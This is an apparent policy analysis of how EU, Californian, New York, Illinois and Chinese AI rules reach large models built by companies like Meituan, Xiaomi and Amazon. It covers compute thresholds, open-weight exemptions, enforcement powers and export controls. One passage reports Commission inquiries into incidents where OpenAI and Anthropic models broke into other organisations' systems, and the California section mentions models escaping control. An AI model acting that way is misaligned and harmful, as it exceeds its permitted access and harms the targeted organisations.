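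Open models are partly exempt. If the licence allows free use, alteration and distribution, and the developer publishes the weights and information about the design, the developer does not have to provide either kind of documentation or appoint a European representative. It still needs the copyright policy and the summary of training content. The model card for LongCat-2.0 contains neither.

LongCat's MIT licence fits these conditions well. Meituan's paid API could complicate this because the exemption covers only models released "without monetisation". But anyone can download LongCat and run it without paying Meituan, so the API fee is probably a charge for an optional service rather than for the model.

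The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk. Meituan would then need the documentation and the representative after all, and it would also have to:

- test the model with current methods, including deliberate attacks on it;
- assess and reduce risks at the European level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office;
- protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft and misuse.

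The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that a planned training run will reach it. It can argue in the notification that the model is not dangerous enough for the duties to apply. Meituan could point to the programming tests on which LongCat-2.0 trails Claude Opus 4.8. The argument would be harder to make for LongCat-2.5, since Meituan advertises that the model beat Anthropic's newer Opus 5 on several tests. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold.

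A company that modifies someone else's model usually doesn't take on these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Cursor exceeded that limit with Composer 2, because its own training used about three times as much compute as the training of Moonshot's base model. A bank that trains LongCat on a few million customer letters would be far below the limit.

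### How far has European enforcement got?

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and restrict access to the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Three percent of Meituan's 2025 revenue would be about 11 billion yuan, roughly what it spends on AI in a year. Its older business makes this sum much larger, because the percentage applies to revenue from meals and hotel bookings as well as from AI. For a lab with Z.ai's 2024 revenue, 3% would be less than 10 million yuan, so the €15 million limit, about 120 million yuan, would apply. That is much less than Meituan's 11 billion yuan but more than a third of the lab's revenue.

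The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Companies with systemic-risk models got additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission targeted developers that had not published their training summaries or had ignored informal questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the companies, so Meituan or Xiaomi could be among them.

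In September a European Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). However, the known investigations concern American labs. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

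*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes criticism that the Commission enforces the Act too slowly and with too few resources. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which several civil society groups say they want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about compute, because the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. This weakness matters especially for LongCat. A check on LongCat-2.0 would have to be accurate to within 1% to be useful.

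### Why do the American state laws miss them?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 used about a tenth of that amount. To reach the threshold with the same design, Meituan would have to train it on about 350 trillion tokens.

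Every developer above the compute threshold has to publish basic information with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without human oversight, or escaping control.

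A developer that also passes the $500 million revenue test must write, publish and follow a safety framework, include the results of its risk assessments with each release, and regularly send the state a summary of risks from its internal use of the model. A young AI lab with a very large model but little revenue is exempt from these extra duties.

The revenue test counts the revenue of affiliates, which are companies under common control. Meituan therefore couldn't avoid the test by moving LongCat into a small subsidiary. California would also add DeepSeek's revenue to that of the hedge fund High-Flyer if Liang Wenfeng controls both.

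New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Law firms disagree about New York's threshold. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the definitions in all three states "materially identical", but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says New York's threshold also includes more than $100 million in compute costs. That figure was in the bill the legislature passed in 2025, which was later amended, so Skadden may be describing the older text.

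The cost test makes little practical difference, because almost any model over the compute limit would meet it too. At 470 trillion operations per second per chip and $5 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $300 million.

Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that auditors need expertise in frontier models and no financial conflicts, and that the company must publish a redacted version of their report. Fines in Illinois and New York reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). These fines are small for Meituan, which takes in $1 million roughly every ten minutes.

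Amazon is the most likely of the five companies to come under these laws. It passes the revenue test and operates in all three states, but it has not published enough about Nova or Ergo for outsiders to estimate their compute. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* estimates that only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, and cites a projection of about 30 by 2027. Meituan roughly tripled its training compute in ten months. At that pace, it would reach the limit in early 2028, but it plans to spend less on AI equipment in 2027, which makes that less likely.

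A federal law could add much larger penalties. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At that rate, fines for a five-day violation would exceed the states' maximum for a first offence. Congress has not passed the bill, which would affect Meituan and Xiaomi only if it covered models below the states' compute limit.

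### What does China's registration test?

China regulates public AI services regardless of compute. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to assess its security and file the service with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In practice, this covers general chatbots. Ant Group completed a filing for its Bailing model in November 2023, and Xiaomi completed one for its MiLM model in May 2024, both well before the companies' current model series.

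The technical requirements that a Chinese standards committee published in February 2024 show what the assessment looks for. They list 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination, breaches of commercial secrets and violations of privacy. The developer has to:

- check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data by hand and find at least 96% acceptable;
- put at least 1,000 questions covering all the risks to the model and get acceptable answers to at least 90%;
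- show that the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse;
- show that it refuses no more than 5% of a separate set of harmless questions.

The last requirement stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive request. But like the safety tests Meituan published for LongCat-Flash, these requirements check what a model will say, not how much it could help a skilled attacker.

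The rules apply to services for the Chinese public, so they cover a chatbot more clearly than model weights on a foreign website. They also exempt AI that a company uses only internally. The CAC is trying to extend its oversight. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the regulator's September 2026 safety framework covers agents and open-source models. The CAC also penalised Jianying and Jimeng AI, two ByteDance apps, for failing to label AI-generated content properly.

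### Would the draft export controls stop open releases?

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. Companies had to start registering certain transfers abroad that day, before the rules were final, according to AsiaOne. Public consultation closed on 15 November.

The draft would restrict the core technology of any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. Exporting restricted technology requires a licence. Using a Chinese model abroad through an API, a website or an app does not count as an export.

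Technology already public through open releases or academic papers is also exempt. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, in the Chinese magazine 南风窗 (2026), applies this exemption to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, as many as LongCat-2.0, which puts it below the size limit. Although it ranks among the top ten, it is exempt because DeepSeek has published the weights. Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0, with more than 2 trillion parameters, is subject to the controls.

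The exemption covers LongCat-2.0 but may not cover Meituan's next model. A new model isn't public until Meituan publishes its weights, so the first upload could itself be the export. The commerce ministry has promised simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology, which suggests that a company may still need permission to release a restricted model openly. LongCat could reach the size limit soon, since it would have to grow by only 25% and it nearly tripled in size between September 2025 and June 2026.

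The draft could also affect outside companies through its rules on training data. It would ban exports of models trained on "core" national data and restrict exports of those trained on "important" data. A delivery or payments company holds detailed records of where people live and what they buy. Meituan's general model does not appear to contain such records, but a private version tuned for its own services might. To run that version on servers abroad for its foreign delivery business, Meituan could need a licence that a lab without such data would not.

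Separate limits apply to agents. One would restrict technology that can choose among 200 or more outside tools with at least 90% accuracy and can succeed 90% of the time when it combines three or more kinds of tool. A company that builds an assistant for thousands of shops and services could reach that limit with a model well below 2 trillion parameters.

A company could face conflicting pressures from Chinese and EU rules. 虎嗅 reports that about 190 organisations had signed the EU's code on labelling AI-generated content by August, none of them Chinese model developers. It argues that pursuing the European market could expose these developers to Chinese limits on sending the weights of advanced models abroad, while staying out would make it more expensive to comply with European rules.

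### Who can regulators actually reach?

AI rules are easier to enforce against a developer that sells other things in the same market, because a fine has little effect on a company with no local office and no assets to seize. Xiaomi sells phones across Europe and Amazon has warehouses there, so both have a business to protect. Meituan does not deliver meals in the EU, so if it ignored a request from the AI Office, the Commission could fine it but might struggle to collect.

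Open weights are harder to control. If the Commission ordered Meituan to withdraw LongCat-2.5, Meituan could delete its official page, but other hosts and users would keep their copies. Some of the Act's duties also make little sense after publication. Protecting the model from theft serves no purpose when anyone can download it, and Meituan can't track incidents on machines it doesn't run.

A developer can use a licence to try to keep an open model out of Europe. Tencent excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea from the licences of several Hunyuan models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that ignores such an exclusion and builds the model into a European product may itself count as the provider. Meituan's MIT licence has no such exclusion. Meituan tells users in its model card to comply with the law, but this doesn't remove its own duties as the provider.

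American law firms describe the reach of the state laws differently. Crowell writes that the laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use. Latham & Watkins describes the Illinois law more narrowly, as applying to a company that develops, deploys or operates a model at least partly in the state. California's law counts letting others use, modify or copy a model as deploying it, so offering a large enough model as a free download would count.

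Many outside companies build models partly for their own use, and the laws treat this use differently. Under the EU AI Act, a model that a company never releases can still count as being on the market if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. The Act could apply if Amazon used an unreleased model to run its German shop, but it would not apply if Meituan used one to plan deliveries in Beijing. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers incidents during a lab's internal tests, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

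Many of these companies already have a powerful regulator for a different business. Chinese financial authorities fined Ant Group and its subsidiaries about 7.1 billion yuan in 2023, mostly for breaches in payments, consumer protection and corporate governance. They can inspect how Ant uses a model to approve a loan, but they aren't responsible for checking whether Ant's Ling model could help someone attack a power station. The CAC regulates AI services, but its tests don't cover that danger either. The European Commission supervises both Amazon's shop, under the Digital Services Act, and Amazon's AI models, so it could more easily combine what it knows about each.

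### Should rules follow the model or the company?

The argument for basing rules on the model is that people can misuse LongCat in the same way whether its developer is a food delivery company or an AI lab. A small lab can build a dangerous model, and a large retailer that only uses a harmless one shouldn't have to write a safety framework. A compute threshold also applies equally to everyone, so regulators don't have to decide which companies count as AI companies.

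Compute is becoming a worse measure of what a model can do. LongCat-2.0 is much better than GPT-4 and probably took about half as much compute. As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold will miss a growing number of capable models. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future.

Rules based on the company suit duties that aren't tied to a single model, such as protecting unreleased weights, controlling internal use and letting staff report dangers. They also don't depend on how Meituan rounds its active parameter count. Their weakness is that they rely on total revenue, which is a good guide to whether Meituan can afford to comply but gives almost no indication of whether it builds dangerous AI.

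Spending on AI would be a better measure. In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested a similar measure for the Carnegie Endowment, with annual AI research spending of $1 billion as a possible threshold. Meituan's AI budget of more than 10 billion yuan exceeds that, though it includes hardware and running costs that might not count as research. Xiaomi's AI research budget for 2026 is more than twice the threshold. A spending rule would still not cover a young lab with a strong model and a small budget, so it would also need a test of the model's abilities.

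California may soon change its definitions. Its Department of Technology must recommend any updates by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would then decide whether to adopt them. If the state lowered its compute threshold to the European level, LongCat-2.5 would probably exceed it. Meituan already exceeds the revenue threshold, so it would then have to publish a safety framework for the first time.
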